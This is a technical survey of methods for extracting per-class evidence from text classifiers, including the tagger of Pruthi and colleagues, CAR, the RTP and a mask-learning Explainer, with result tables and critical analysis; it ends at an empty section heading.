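The sentiment experiment used 25,000 labelled IMDb reviews for training. The human-marked evidence came from *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) and covered 1,800 reviews, split into 1,200 for training, 300 for development and 300 for testing. The reviews averaged more than 600 words.

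The second task was to decide whether a sentence from a news article contains propaganda. It had 10,800 training sentences and 4,000 test sentences. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019) supplied the underlying dataset, in which fragments that use any of 18 propaganda techniques are marked. Pruthi and colleagues reduced the marks to a yes-or-no label for each sentence and used the marks themselves for only 5% of the sentences.

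They scored the extracts by F1 over tokens, which combines precision (the share of extracted tokens that the annotator marked) with recall (the share of marked tokens that the model extracted). All figures are averages over five random seeds.

| Method | Sentiment F1 | Propaganda F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most attended tokens | 27.7 | 27.4 |
| Attention trained on the marks | 43.1 | 34.2 |
| CRF tagger without the classification task | 42.6 | 39.1 |
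| Tagger and classifier trained together | 45.4 | 41.5 |
| The same, given the predicted label | 46.3 | 41.2 |
| The same, given the true label | 46.8 | 45.0 |

Joint training added 2.8 points on sentiment and 2.4 on propaganda. Giving the tagger the predicted label added another 0.9 points on sentiment but lowered the propaganda score by 0.3, which is small enough to be noise. The joint model needed only about 100 marked reviews to beat attention trained on the same marks. With fewer, attention did better on sentiment because it had no new parameters to train.

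Pruthi and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit on propaganda to the classifier's wrong predictions. Its F1 was only 64.9 on that task, compared with 93.2% accuracy on sentiment. Wrong labels are especially harmful on this task because sentences without propaganda have no marked words. If the classifier misses a propaganda sentence, the tagger uses the "no propaganda" weights, which were trained without any marked words, so it will probably miss the fragment. If the classifier wrongly predicts propaganda, every token the tagger extracts counts as an error.

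The 45.0 was obtained with the true label, which shows the tagger which sentences contain no evidence. Some of the 3.8-point gain over the predicted label may therefore come from correctly returning nothing for those sentences. Pruthi and colleagues rightly call the true-label result an upper bound.

On sentiment, using the true label instead of the predicted one raised F1 by only 0.5 points, which is surprisingly little. The classifier got about 7% of reviews wrong, and if every wrong label had ruined the extract, F1 would have fallen by about 3 points, assuming a similar error rate on the marked reviews. The tagger may have done badly on the misclassified reviews even with the right label, or changing the label may have left much of the extract unchanged. In the second case, the extracts are less class-specific than the design suggests. The overlap between the two extracts for each review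 would help to decide between these explanations, but Pruthi and colleagues do not report it.

An F1 of 46 may also understate the quality of the extracts. One annotator, who co-wrote the 2007 paper, marked all 1,800 reviews. Zaidan and colleagues told annotators that they need not mark everything, so the model can lose points for good evidence that nobody marked. In a separate comparison of four people, the least thorough marked about 5 passages per review and the most thorough about 11. Only 40% of the passages marked by the most thorough person overlapped with any marked by the least thorough.

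### Asking for the other label

Pruthi and colleagues show extracts for both labels from two mixed reviews, which they say they did not cherry-pick. The first is the comedy review whose "negative" extract repeats the newspaper critics' opinion, which the reviewer rejects. The tagger's "positive" extract consists of "an enjoyable movie and a good time" and the single word "one" from "this is one to see".

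The second review is about thrillers. For "negative", the tagger extracted "Most are unnecessarily complicated" and the word "cumbersome". For "positive", it extracted "textbook example of what a clever script and good direction is all about". The extracts fit their labels well, but the complaints are about thrillers in general, and the praise is for *The Fugitive*, which the reviewer seems to mention for comparison. A reader who saw only the extracts would take both as opinions of the film under review.

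Pruthi and colleagues say that extracts for each class could be especially useful when a text has features of several classes or the classifier is less certain. The two reviews illustrate this use, but the paper does not test it. Every F1 score compares an extract with marks for the true label, even when the tagger produced the extract from a wrong prediction, so none measures how well the tagger finds the complaints in a positive review.

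This gap is serious because Zaidan and colleagues' annotator marked only passages that supported the correct label, leaving the complaints in positive reviews unmarked. The tagger therefore learns what negative evidence looks like only from negative reviews, and has to extrapolate to find it in a positive one. This may work when complaints are phrased the same way in both kinds of review. But a harsh sentence in a negative review usually gives the reviewer's own verdict on the film, while in a positive review it is more likely to be a concession, someone else's opinion or a remark about another film. A tagger that had learned only from harsh sentences in negative reviews would make the sort of mistake seen in the comedy review.

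The marked reviews also leave out the hardest cases, because the dataset contains only reviews with rather high or rather low ratings, though Zaidan and colleagues point out that most of these still mix praise, criticism and description. Even people can disagree about which label a passage supports. In their comparison of annotators, one person marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as support for "positive", and another, who had misread the review as negative, marked part of the same passage as support for "negative".

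For propaganda, it makes little sense to ask the extractor for evidence of the other label, because annotators marked no passages as evidence that a sentence is *not* propaganda, and it is hard to say what such a passage would be.

A better test would have annotators mark the evidence for both labels in the same reviews. The extra time seems manageable, since marking evidence roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four annotators whom Zaidan and colleagues timed. Researchers could then measure F1 for the rival label directly and train the tagger on the cases missing from its current training data.

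### Why sharing an encoder is not enough

Even if the extracts matched the human marks perfectly for both labels, they would not show how the classifier produced its label. BERT computes the label from the full text, and the CRF chooses the extract afterwards. Deleting the CRF after training would leave every prediction unchanged. The marks don't depend on the classifier either, so if two classifiers relied on different words, their taggers would still be trained towards the same marked passages.

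The tagger and the classifier share BERT, which is the best argument for a connection between them. The tagger works from vectors that classification training has shaped, and the gain from joint training shows that this helps it find evidence. But the two models apply different weights to those vectors. Suppose each vector had just two numbers, one responding to the film's genre and the other to complaints. The classifier could use only the first and the tagger only the second. For the sentence about the horror film that lacks cohesion, the classifier would predict "negative" because of "horror", while the tagger would extract "lacks cohesion". The extract would match the human marks perfectly but play no part in the prediction. Using attention as the tagger's input (45.2 on sentiment) doesn't remove the problem, because the CRF still learns whichever combination of attention values best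 predicts the marks.

Zaidan and Eisner (2008) had already faced a version of this problem in *Modeling Annotators*. They used the same classify-then-extract factorisation, but to improve the classifier. Their classifier was linear, with one weight per word, and their CRF could use a word's identity only through that weight, apart from a few punctuation marks and function words that help to locate the edges of a phrase. For example, if the classifier gave "succeeds" a weight of 0.13, the odds that an annotator would mark it in a positive review rose about sevenfold. The model could therefore predict that people mark "great" only by increasing the classifier's weight for that word. Zaidan and Eisner acknowledged that a separate tagging feature for "great" would predict the marks better, but they left it out because the model could then account for the marks without changing the classifier.

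Pruthi and colleagues' tagger has this kind of separate route because it applies its own weights to every BERT vector. That suits their aim of finding evidence, but it does not support their further suggestion that extracts for each class could help "validate the model behaviour". If a review scores 0.55 for "positive", a person could use the two extracts to see that the text contains both praise and complaints. Only a deletion test would show that those passages caused the low confidence, and Pruthi and colleagues report none.

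The weakness of this method is that the tagger learns from human marks, not that the classifier reads the whole text. Brinner and Zarrieß also train their classifier on unaltered texts, and they argue that this is why their extracts explain the actual classification without determining it. But their extractor learns from the classifier's output and needs no human marks.

### What training on human marks does to a classifier

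Recent studies have tested whether training on human marks makes the classifier itself rely on the marked words. Most did so by training a network's attention towards the marks rather than by adding a tagger.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained sentiment classifiers with an extra penalty for any difference between the top layer's attention and the human marks. They measured agreement by how reliably an attribution ranks marked tokens above unmarked ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Agreement for top-layer attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6. For DecompX, an attribution method that follows contributions through the whole network and was not targeted in training, it went from 58.5 to 58.4. Agreement for lower-layer attention also barely changed. The penalty changed the attention it applied to, but the rest of the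 network seems to have kept using unmarked words.

Ferreira and colleagues forced a deeper change by penalising attention combined across all layers and requiring the penalty to be close to its minimum. Agreement for a version of DecompX then rose from 57.5 to 81.3, but classification F1 fell from 93.0 to 90.8 on the development data and from 91.2 to 89.2 on IMDb reviews. They used only one pretrained model and one task, so the drop in F1 may differ for other models and tasks.

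*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) also found that agreement with human marks is easy to raise. The overlap score rose from 0.019 without supervision to 0.572 at the strongest setting. Its explanations scored 0.417 on comprehensiveness, which was competitive with other attention-based models but lower than a BERT model explained with LIME, a method that does not use human marks.

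Better classification doesn't prove that the marks taught the model to use the right words. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also trained attention towards randomly chosen tokens, and often got similar improvements. They suspect that both kinds of training work mainly by adding noise, which reduces overfitting. SHAP explanations did not move towards the marks.

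Human marks did help when the data contained a strong spurious cue. Herrewijnen and colleagues altered the punctuation in some of 500 training reviews, so that positive ones had exclamation marks and negative ones had question marks. With three-quarters of the reviews altered, ordinary BERT scored an F1 of 0.55 on unaltered reviews. With one of the penalties they tried, training attention towards human marks raised this to 0.83, compared with 0.57 for random tokens. So the marks can change what a classifier relies on, although the change did not show up in SHAP. The improvement was partial, because BERT still scored close to zero, with or without the marks, when the test reviews had the opposite punctuation.

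*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025), the study closest to Pruthi and colleagues' design, trained taggers on human marks across six datasets and four pretrained models. It found no relation between how well a tagger learned the marks and the marks' sufficiency for a classifier. Six datasets are few for a correlation, but comparisons of individual texts didn't show a relation either. A tagger's F1 therefore gives little reason to expect that the classifier depends on the words the tagger extracts. Kamp and colleagues also mention earlier work in which training attention on human marks helped classification more than training a tagger alongside the classifier. One explanation they offer is that the classifier doesn't fully use what the shared layers learn from the marks.

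How much a classifier needs the marked words varies by task. When Zaidan and colleagues removed the marked phrases from their training reviews, the resulting classifier did much worse on the test reviews. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) describes a different pattern for pathology reports, where the task was to identify a cancer's primary site. The marked passages made up about 4% of the text on average, and models trained on them alone did far worse than models trained on the rest of the text. Many of the passages were only a few words long, so the models trained on them had little to learn from. Still, the other models could learn much of the task from text that no expert had marked as evidence.

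## Training per-class extractors without marked evidence

Most labelled datasets contain no marked evidence. A model can still learn to extract passages from them if it is rewarded when a second network can predict the label from the extract. However, the model can also get this reward by extracting words that no reader would accept as evidence.

### One extract per text

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a selector and a predictor together on beer reviews that came with ratings but no marks. The selector gives every word a probability of selection. A random draw from these probabilities produces the mask z, and the predictor sees only the words that the mask keeps. Training minimises the average, over such draws, of

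(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The second term counts the selected words. The third counts the switches between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases. Two five-word phrases usually make four switches, while ten scattered words make twenty. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily each count is penalised. A review has too many possible masks to try them all, so Lei and colleagues sample a few per review and estimate the gradient from those.

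The extracts mostly came from sentences about the right aspect of the beer. In 994 test reviews, annotators had recorded which aspect each sentence described. For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words fell in sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model that selected words by attention. The figures for smell were 95.1% and 88.4%, and for palate 80.2% and 65.3%. This test measures whether the selected words are on topic, but not whether they support the rating.

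### Degeneration

That objective does not require the selected words to mean anything. The selector reads the whole review, so it can work out the label itself and signal it to the predictor. Chang and colleagues describe a selector that picks one comma from every text in one class and one full stop from every text in the other. The predictor learns which mark goes with which class, and the model achieves high accuracy with the shortest possible extracts. This is degeneration, an extreme case of encoding (information about the label carried by which words the selector picks).

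Degeneration is harder to spot in real models. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) retrained the model of Lei and colleagues to predict whether a beer's appearance got a good or a bad rating, penalizing extracts that had more than three pieces or covered more than 20% of the words. The selector tended to pick colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most reviewers start describing a beer's appearance with its colour, whatever they go on to say about it, so the paper treats this choice as a clue that the model had degenerated. The clue isn't conclusive, since some drinkers may well rate dark beers higher.

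To fix this, the paper added a third network, the complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the words left out of the extract. Training penalises the selector when the complement predictor succeeds. Selecting only a comma would then be a poor choice, because all the real evidence would remain outside the extract. The model still produces only one extract per text, and a selector can also create correlations between trivial words and labels that are absent from a clean dataset. The subtitle of *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) names this risk.

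Larger pretrained networks have made degeneration worse. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared BERT with the GRU, a smaller network that reads a text word by word. When the standard two-part model extracted evidence about the aroma of beers, its F1 against human marks was 41.8 with a one-layer GRU and 32.0 with BERT. Switching from the GRU to BERT lowered the scores of three newer variants by between 11 and 15 points. In 47.7% of the test texts, the BERT version predicted the right label from an extract that included at most 20% of the marked words and consisted of at least 30% punctuation, articles, pronouns and similar tokens.

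Yuan and colleagues traced the problem to BERT's last layers, where the vectors for different words in a text become so similar that a selector can hardly distinguish evidence from filler. Their method uses the early layers of the pretrained network as the selector and the later layers as the predictor. It improved F1 by up to 17 points over earlier methods that used pretrained networks, but it too computes one mask per text.

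### Three networks for each class

Chang and colleagues designed Class-wise Adversarial Rationalization (CAR) to extract evidence for each label separately. For the label "positive", it trains three networks:

1. The factual selector extracts words from positive reviews.
2. The counterfactual selector extracts words from negative reviews.
3. The discriminator receives an extract Z and outputs D(Z), the probability that Z came from a positive review.

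Three more networks do the same for "negative". The discriminator for "positive" learns to tell the two kinds of extract apart by minimising

−P(positive) · E[log D(Z) | positive] − P(negative) · E[log(1 − D(Z)) | negative]

where E is the average over reviews with the given label. Training rewards both selectors for raising D(Z). The factual selector and the discriminator therefore have compatible objectives, while the counterfactual selector does well only when the discriminator mistakes its extracts for extracts from positive reviews.

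Both selectors also pay a penalty for length and fragmentation:

λ₁ |average share of words selected − α| + λ₂ · (average number of switches)

Here α is the target length of an extract, about 20% of the text for Amazon reviews and 10% for beer and hotel reviews. Lei and colleagues penalised every additional word, but the penalty here also applies when extracts are too short. A selector therefore has to find words for its label even in reviews that offer little support for that label. Because the target applies to the average length, the selector can take fewer words from some reviews and more from others.

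In practice, the two selectors for a label share one network, which takes the true label as an extra input to switch between factual and counterfactual mode. All the discriminators also share a network. The true label of a new review is unknown, so after training CAR runs every selector in factual mode. To find both the praise and the complaints in a review, a user runs the "positive" and "negative" selectors. Chang and colleagues justify using factual mode by arguing that both modes pick the same words once training has converged, and that the factual mode has seen more of those words.

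With more than two labels, CAR trains three networks for each label, and the counterfactual selector learns from all texts with any other label. Chang and colleagues left the theory for this case to future work.

### Why matching favours words with unequal rates

Their main theorem describes the words that the selectors for a label would pick under ideal conditions. It treats a text as an unordered set of words. It also assumes that, within a class, each word occurs independently of the others, and that the selectors pick each word independently.

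For the label "positive", let Pᵢ be the share of positive reviews that contain word i, and Qᵢ the share of negative reviews that contain it. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the shares in which the factual and counterfactual selectors pick it. A selector can pick only words that are in the review, so pᵢ cannot exceed Pᵢ and qᵢ cannot exceed Qᵢ. The first part of the theorem gives the counterfactual selector's best response to any factual selector:

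qᵢ = min(pᵢ, Qᵢ)

The counterfactual selector picks each word at the same rate as the factual selector, up to the rate at which the word occurs in negative reviews. The proof assumes an ideal discriminator, for which D(z) = P(z, positive) / [P(z, positive) + P(z, negative)], and shows that the counterfactual selector's reward is concave in qᵢ and peaks at qᵢ = pᵢ.

As an invented example, suppose there are equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The word "excellent" occurs in 40% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones, while a comma occurs in 90% of each.

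| Word | Highest rate for the factual selector | Highest rate for the counterfactual selector | Discriminator's output when it sees the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 40% | 10% | 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.80 |
| comma | 90% | 90% | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.50 |

If the factual selector picks "excellent" wherever it occurs, the counterfactual selector can pick it only a quarter as often. An extract with "excellent" then gets 0.80 from the discriminator, and an empty extract gets 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.40. Averaged over positive reviews, the factual selector's reward is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.56. If it picked "excellent" in only 10% of positive reviews, the counterfactual selector could match that rate and the reward would fall to 0.50. If the factual selector picks commas instead, its reward is 0.50 however often it picks them, because the counterfactual selector can pick them just as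 often.

The comma signal fails in CAR because a separate selector is rewarded for picking commas from texts of the other class, until commas no longer indicate the class. The two-part model uses one selector for both classes, and its training doesn't prevent that selector from picking commas for only one of them.

The second part of the theorem adds the length limit, under some further assumptions about the objective. The best factual selector then picks only words with Pᵢ greater than Qᵢ. It picks each of them either wherever it occurs or not at all, with at most one exception. Among the sets of words that fit within the limit, it chooses the one that maximises

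the average over positive reviews of h( P(selected words | positive) / P(selected words) )

where h is an increasing function. If h is the logarithm, this is the part of the mutual information between the words and the label that concerns "positive". Mutual information measures how much the words reduce uncertainty about the label. The experiments used h(x) = x, as in the example above.

From this, Chang and colleagues conclude that CAR will not suffer from degeneration, but the theorem supports that conclusion only for texts without word order. Real selectors read words in sequence and can pick one comma over another because of its position, which the proof doesn't cover. Ignoring order also hides a problem with negation. From "This is not bad", a selector can take "This is" and "bad" and leave out "not". Because "bad" is more common in negative reviews, the extract looks like evidence for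 "negative", although the sentence is mild praise. Chang and colleagues warned the participants in their reader test about this problem.

A more general weakness is that the matching rule compares only how often words occur in each class. Suppose "horror" occurs in 8% of negative film reviews and 3% of positive ones. The counterfactual selector for "negative" reads positive reviews, so it can pick "horror" in at most 3% of them, and the discriminator gives an extract of "horror" a score of 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.03) = 0.73. CAR picks "horror" for "negative" and "excellent" for "positive" because each word is more common in that class. The theorem guards against words that are equally common in both classes, but not against spurious correlations.

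CAR's objective also rewards the selector for choosing remarks about the wrong aspect of a product. In the beer data of Lei and colleagues, the average correlation between ratings for different aspects was 0.635. When Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier on appearance ratings alone, it also predicted aroma and palate ratings well. Praise for a beer's smell is thus more common in reviews that rate its appearance highly, so the objective rewards using it as evidence about appearance.

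### Reviews with their own lists of pros and cons

Pruthi and colleagues had no marked evidence for the rival label to test their tagger against. Chang and colleagues obtained marks for both labels from Amazon reviews in which customers listed a product's advantages and disadvantages under the headings "pros:" and "cons:". They took the first 100 tokens after each heading as the evidence for that label, which gave them 100 marked book reviews and 312 marked electronics reviews. They trained on two-star and four-star reviews because these were more likely to mix praise and criticism.

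CAR was compared with a method that explains a fixed classifier. That method first trains a classifier on full reviews, then trains one selector per label to raise the classifier's score for that label.

| Reviews | Method | Label | Share of text selected (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | CAR | true | 20.9 | 68.7 | 31.9 | 43.6 |
| Books | Fixed classifier | true | 20.2 | 64.5 | 28.8 | 39.8 |
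| Books | CAR | rival | 15.2 | 72.2 | 20.2 | 31.5 |
| Books | Fixed classifier | rival | 27.9 | 70.2 | 35.8 | 47.4 |
| Electronics | CAR | true | 21.2 | 70.0 | 34.7 | 46.4 |
| Electronics | Fixed classifier | true | 18.6 | 64.1 | 27.8 | 38.8 |
| Electronics | CAR | rival | 10.2 | 76.4 | 13.6 | 23.1 |
| Electronics | Fixed classifier | rival | 15.3 | 72.6 | 19.5 | 30.7 |

CAR did best for the true label. The two-part model of Lei and colleagues, which produces only one extract, got an F1 of 29.5 on books and 31.3 on electronics. For the rival label, CAR had a lower F1 than the other method but selected much less text. Chang and colleagues set the length only for the true label, and on books the other method's rival extracts were almost twice as long as CAR's. Longer extracts catch more of the marked words, so the F1 scores for the rival label are weak evidence of which method is better. CAR's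 precision was higher by 2.0 points on books and 3.8 on electronics. But shorter extracts tend to have higher precision, because a selector that picks fewer words can keep to the clearest ones, so this advantage might vanish at equal lengths.

The precision figures are also less impressive than they look, because more than half of the text was marked for the rival label. The marked share, which is length times precision divided by recall, is about 54% on books and 57% on electronics, and randomly chosen words would have roughly the same precision. CAR's rival extracts beat chance by about 18 points on books and 19 on electronics, which is still good evidence that it finds complaints in positive reviews and praise in negative ones.

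The beer and hotel reviews have marked evidence for the true label only. CAR had the highest F1 on five of the six aspects. On beers it scored 59.9 for appearance and 50.9 for palate, against 56.2 and 47.5 for the two-part model. For aroma it scored 40.1, far below the two-part model's 57.3. Chang and colleagues suggest that the marked passages about aroma often mix praise and criticism, so a method that separates the two misses part of each passage. They add that CAR sometimes filled its quota with praise for another aspect. The beer results also provide almost no information about evidence for "negative", since only 13 of the 936 marked reviews for appearance were negative.

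All these scores are somewhat optimistic because, for every method, the researchers tried several settings and reported the best result on the test marks among those that came within two percentage points of the target length.

### Can the extracts mislead readers?

If a rival extract reads like evidence for the rival label, people who see only that extract should guess that label. Chang and colleagues tested this with crowd workers on 100 reviews per dataset, blocking out every unselected word. For beer and hotel reviews, the workers guessed both the rating (positive or negative) and which of three aspects the extract was about. The researchers told them that some extracts might be tricks.

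These are the results for CAR. The last column gives the corresponding score for extracts that support the true label.

| Aspect | Rival rating guessed | Aspect guessed correctly | Both, rival label | Both, true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 68% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Beer: aroma | 59% | 17% | 13% | 42% |
| Beer: palate | 69% | 51% | 43% | 68% |
| Hotel: location | 53% | 77% | 41% | 74% |
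| Hotel: service | 56% | 62% | 36% | 78% |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 62% | 13% | 8% | 52% |
| Guessing at random | 50% | 33% | 17% | 17% |

Chang and colleagues emphasise the combined score, on which CAR beat the other methods in nearly every case. This score is misleading for hotels. 77% of the workers recognised that an extract was about the location, but only 53% guessed the rival rating, which, with 100 reviews, is indistinguishable from chance. If the two guesses were unrelated, the combined score would be 41%, as the table shows. The rival extracts for location were on topic but didn't read as evidence for the rival rating. The beer extracts for appearance and palate misled readers about the rating more often (68% and 69%), although fewer readers recognised the aspect.

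Hotel cleanliness shows the opposite pattern. CAR misled readers about the rating 69% of the time according to the paper's main text, or 62% according to the table in its appendix. Both figures are above chance, but only 13% of readers recognised the topic as cleanliness. Reviewers tend to write briefly and one-sidedly about whether a hotel was clean, so there was often no rival evidence to find, and the selector took complaints or praise about something else that matched the rival sentiment.

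One of the paper's own showcase examples has this fault. For a positive rating of a beer's appearance, CAR extracted "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention", and for the rival label, "really light body like water". The second phrase comes from the part of the review about how the beer feels in the mouth. A reader who took it as a complaint about appearance would be wrong, even though it is clearly negative and comes from the right review.

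### Masks scored by the classifier

CAR is trained without a classifier of full texts, whereas Brinner and Zarrieß's Rationalized Transformer Predictor (RTP), presented in 2024, is built around one. A single BERT model reads the text once and outputs a probability and a mask for each class. Each mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every token.

To get readable phrases, the RTP uses the smoothing from MaRC, the mask search by the same researchers. For each token i and each class, the model outputs a weight wᵢ and a width σᵢ. The mask value of token j is

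mⱼ = sigmoid( Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(−d(i, j)² / σᵢ) )

where d(i, j) is the distance between the two tokens and the sigmoid is the logistic function. Training pulls the widths towards 3. At that width, a token's weight counts for 72% as much at the next token, 26% two tokens away and 5% three tokens away.

The classifier trains on the full, unaltered text. To train the masks, the model makes two altered copies of the text for each correct class c. One keeps the tokens under the mask and fades the rest towards uninformative filler, and the other does the reverse. Both copies go back through the same model, and the masks train to minimise

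cross-entropy on the kept text + max(0, probability of c on the remaining text − α) + penalties on size and smoothness

The first two terms serve the same purpose as their counterparts in MaRC, except that the second has no effect once the probability falls below the small threshold α.

The five-word review from earlier shows how the terms work. Its linear classifier gave "clever" a weight of +1.6 and "enjoyable" +1.2, while "dull", "cumbersome" and "horror" had weights that summed to −2.9. A mask for "positive" that keeps only "clever" gives a probability of 0.83, so the cross-entropy is 0.18. The remaining words give 0.15, which adds 0.05 if α is 0.1. Keeping "enjoyable" too raises the first probability to 0.94 and lowers the second to 0.05, so the total falls from 0.24 to 0.06. The mask will include "enjoyable" unless doing so increases the size penalty by more than 0.18.

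The model doesn't learn to classify the altered copies. Training uses its outputs on them only to improve the masks. In a two-part model, by contrast, the predictor adapts to whatever the selector sends, which is how it can learn to treat a comma as a sign of the "positive" class. The RTP only partly separates learning the masks from learning to classify, because the masks and the class probabilities come from the same BERT layers. Every update that improves the masks therefore also changes the classifier, though the classification scores suggest that this does little harm.

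### Results of the RTP

The table below uses results from the paper's August 2025 revision, which reports new runs. The ranking score (the area under the precision-recall curve) measures how well each method ranks human-marked tokens above the rest. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are averages over extracts of 5% to 95% of the tokens. Higher is better for ranking and comprehensiveness, and lower is better for sufficiency.

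| Method | Films: ranking | Films: sufficiency | Films: comprehensiveness | Biology: ranking | Biology: sufficiency | Biology: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.316 | 0.227 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.194 | 0.191 |
| Tagger trained on human marks | 0.670 | 0.001 | 0.638 | 0.557 | 0.005 | 0.396 |
| Shapley values | 0.442 | −0.029 | 0.827 | 0.309 | −0.012 | 0.587 |
| Network trained on MaRC's extracts | 0.565 | −0.016 | 0.652 | 0.431 | 0.044 | 0.503 |
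| Two-part model | 0.516 | −0.024 | 0.210 | 0.272 | −0.052 | 0.367 |
| CAR | 0.384 | – | – | 0.314 | – | – |
| RTP | 0.567 | −0.029 | 0.851 | 0.445 | 0.088 | 0.697 |

The RTP agreed with human marks better than any other method not trained on them. It also beat the tagger trained on marks at finding whole passages in film reviews (0.203 against 0.144, on a measure of overlap between passages). Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the tagger's lower score to the test reviews having more extensive marks than the training reviews. Human marks played a small part in the RTP's success, because the researchers used them to choose which training epoch to keep for the RTP and the other trained models.

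The two-part model did well on film reviews, which have one label each, but badly on the biology abstracts, which can have several. CAR did better than it on the abstracts, but both were far behind the RTP. This fits the view that separate extracts matter most when a text has several labels. On film reviews, CAR was barely better than random scores, and much worse than in the original paper. Brinner and Zarrieß tested their own version of CAR, which used one BERT model to select words for all classes and another as the discriminator. The original used smaller recurrent networks and a separate selector for each class. Since BERT made the selectors that Yuan and colleagues tested much worse, CAR's low score may be due more to the new version than to the idea behind CAR.

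A network trained to imitate MaRC's extracts ranked the marked tokens better than MaRC itself, scoring 0.565 against 0.428 on film reviews. Brinner and Zarrieß suggest that a mask search on a single text can exploit quirks in how the classifier responds to that text. These quirks differ between texts, so a network trained on thousands of texts mostly learns the pattern the texts share. The same explanation applies to the RTP.

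The comprehensiveness scores need more caution. Shapley values have an advantage on this measure because of how they are computed, but so does the RTP, whose training directly lowers the probability of the correct class on the remaining text. The methods also explained different classifiers, a standard BERT classifier for the Shapley values and the RTP itself for its masks. A classifier that reacts more strongly to missing words gives any explanation a higher score, so a fairer test would compute Shapley values for the RTP's own classifier.

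The scores also changed between versions, which is another reason not to read much into the ranking. On film reviews, the RTP scored 0.803 in the 2024 version, below Shapley values at 0.827, but 0.851 in the revision, above Shapley values. On the biology abstracts, its comprehensiveness rose from 0.565 to 0.697 and its classification F1 from 0.710 to 0.777. The researchers say that results on these abstracts vary a lot between training runs.

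### What the two methods explain

CAR's extracts describe the labelled data, because its selectors and discriminators learn which words distinguish the texts of one class from those of another, without input from any separate classifier. If CAR were trained on the same reviews as a film-review classifier, its extracts would be the same whether that classifier relied on "horror" or ignored it. Chang and colleagues suggest using CAR to explain a black-box classifier by treating its prediction as the label, but as they describe it, the prediction only determines which selector runs in factual mode and which in counterfactual mode. CAR can help establish the support claim if a reader checks the extract against the full text, but it can't test the dependence claim.

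The RTP's masks, by contrast, depend on how one classifier responds when words are hidden. If that classifier ignored "horror", hiding the word would change neither probability in the objective, and the size penalty would push the word out of the mask. The masks are therefore evidence for the dependence claim, but only for the RTP's own classifier, because the two are trained together. Using the RTP would mean replacing a classifier already in use.

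Brinner and Zarrieß are inconsistent about the process claim. In the revision, they credit their training with "teaching the model to use the rationales to correctly report on its own reasoning". In their limitations section, they write that word scores do not completely describe the model's inner workings, and that its actual reasoning most likely cannot be expressed so simply. The second statement is better supported, because high comprehensiveness cannot prove the process claim.

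The RTP is also less useful than CAR for rival labels. Its objective makes altered copies only for the correct classes of a text. For every other class, the mask receives only the penalties on size and smoothness. When the RTP trains on film reviews, nothing rewards the "negative" mask for keeping the complaints in a positive review, and the penalties slightly favor an empty mask. Brinner and Zarrieß use a weaker size penalty for incorrect classes because nothing pushes those masks to grow. The mask may still highlight complaints because the model has learned to find them in negative reviews, but training works against this. CAR, by contrast, trains a selector for "negative" on positive reviews. The RTP's strength is separating the evidence for several correct labels, as in the biology abstracts.

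The published scores don't measure how well MaRC would do on rival labels, because they all concern correct classes. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) later applied MaRC to cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with a classifier that predicts whether the court will find a violation. The study searched for evidence of the predicted outcome rather than the true one. It calls this the realistic scenario, since a user with a new case doesn't know the outcome. As its title indicates, legal experts disagreed with the techniques it examined.

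### Learning masks for an existing classifier

Another approach is to freeze the classifier and train a separate network to produce the masks. *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) adapts such a method from images to token sequences. The separate network, called the Explainer, outputs one mask per class. The mask values scale the token embeddings before they enter the classifier, so a value of 0.25 shortens a token's embedding without changing its direction.

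Like the RTP's objective, the Explainer's rewards correct classification of the masked sequence and penalises large or ragged masks. For the remaining tokens, the RTP lowers the probability of one class, while the Explainer learns to leave the classifier as uncertain as possible among all classes. This requires a classifier that returns roughly equal probabilities for a blank input. Berman and colleagues' classifier did not, because it averaged over all token positions, so they had to apply the mask again just before the averaging.

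They tested the method on DNA. The classifier assigned each sequence to one of 4 superkingdoms, 55 phyla and 1,878 genera.

| Input | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.1% | 97.4% | 71.7% |
| Masked sequence | 98.4% | 95.5% | 69.9% |
| Inverted mask | 46.7% | 28.2% | 5.7% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4% | 52.6% | 40.9% |

These are balanced accuracies, which give every class equal weight. The masks clearly identify tokens that the classifier depends on, since inverting them ruins its accuracy, but they are not very selective. The average mask value was 0.73, and about two-thirds were above 0.5. Rounding, which turns a mask into an extract, lowered accuracy by 43 points at the phylum level even though most of the sequence remained. The classifier had evidently used many tokens that the mask only weakened but rounding removed.

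The Explainer's main advantage is speed. It took under 16 hours to train and then produced masks for 103,638 test sequences in 20 minutes, while LIME needed 26 seconds for each sequence at each level. Berman and colleagues expect the method to carry over easily to text, but they tested it only on DNA. The Explainer's objective has the same gap as the RTP's. When a sequence does not belong to a class, only the size and smoothness penalties apply to that class's mask, and an empty mask minimizes both. A user who asked for evidence of a rival class might therefore get an empty mask even if the classifier had given that class a substantial probability.

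## Asking a language model for the evidence behind each label

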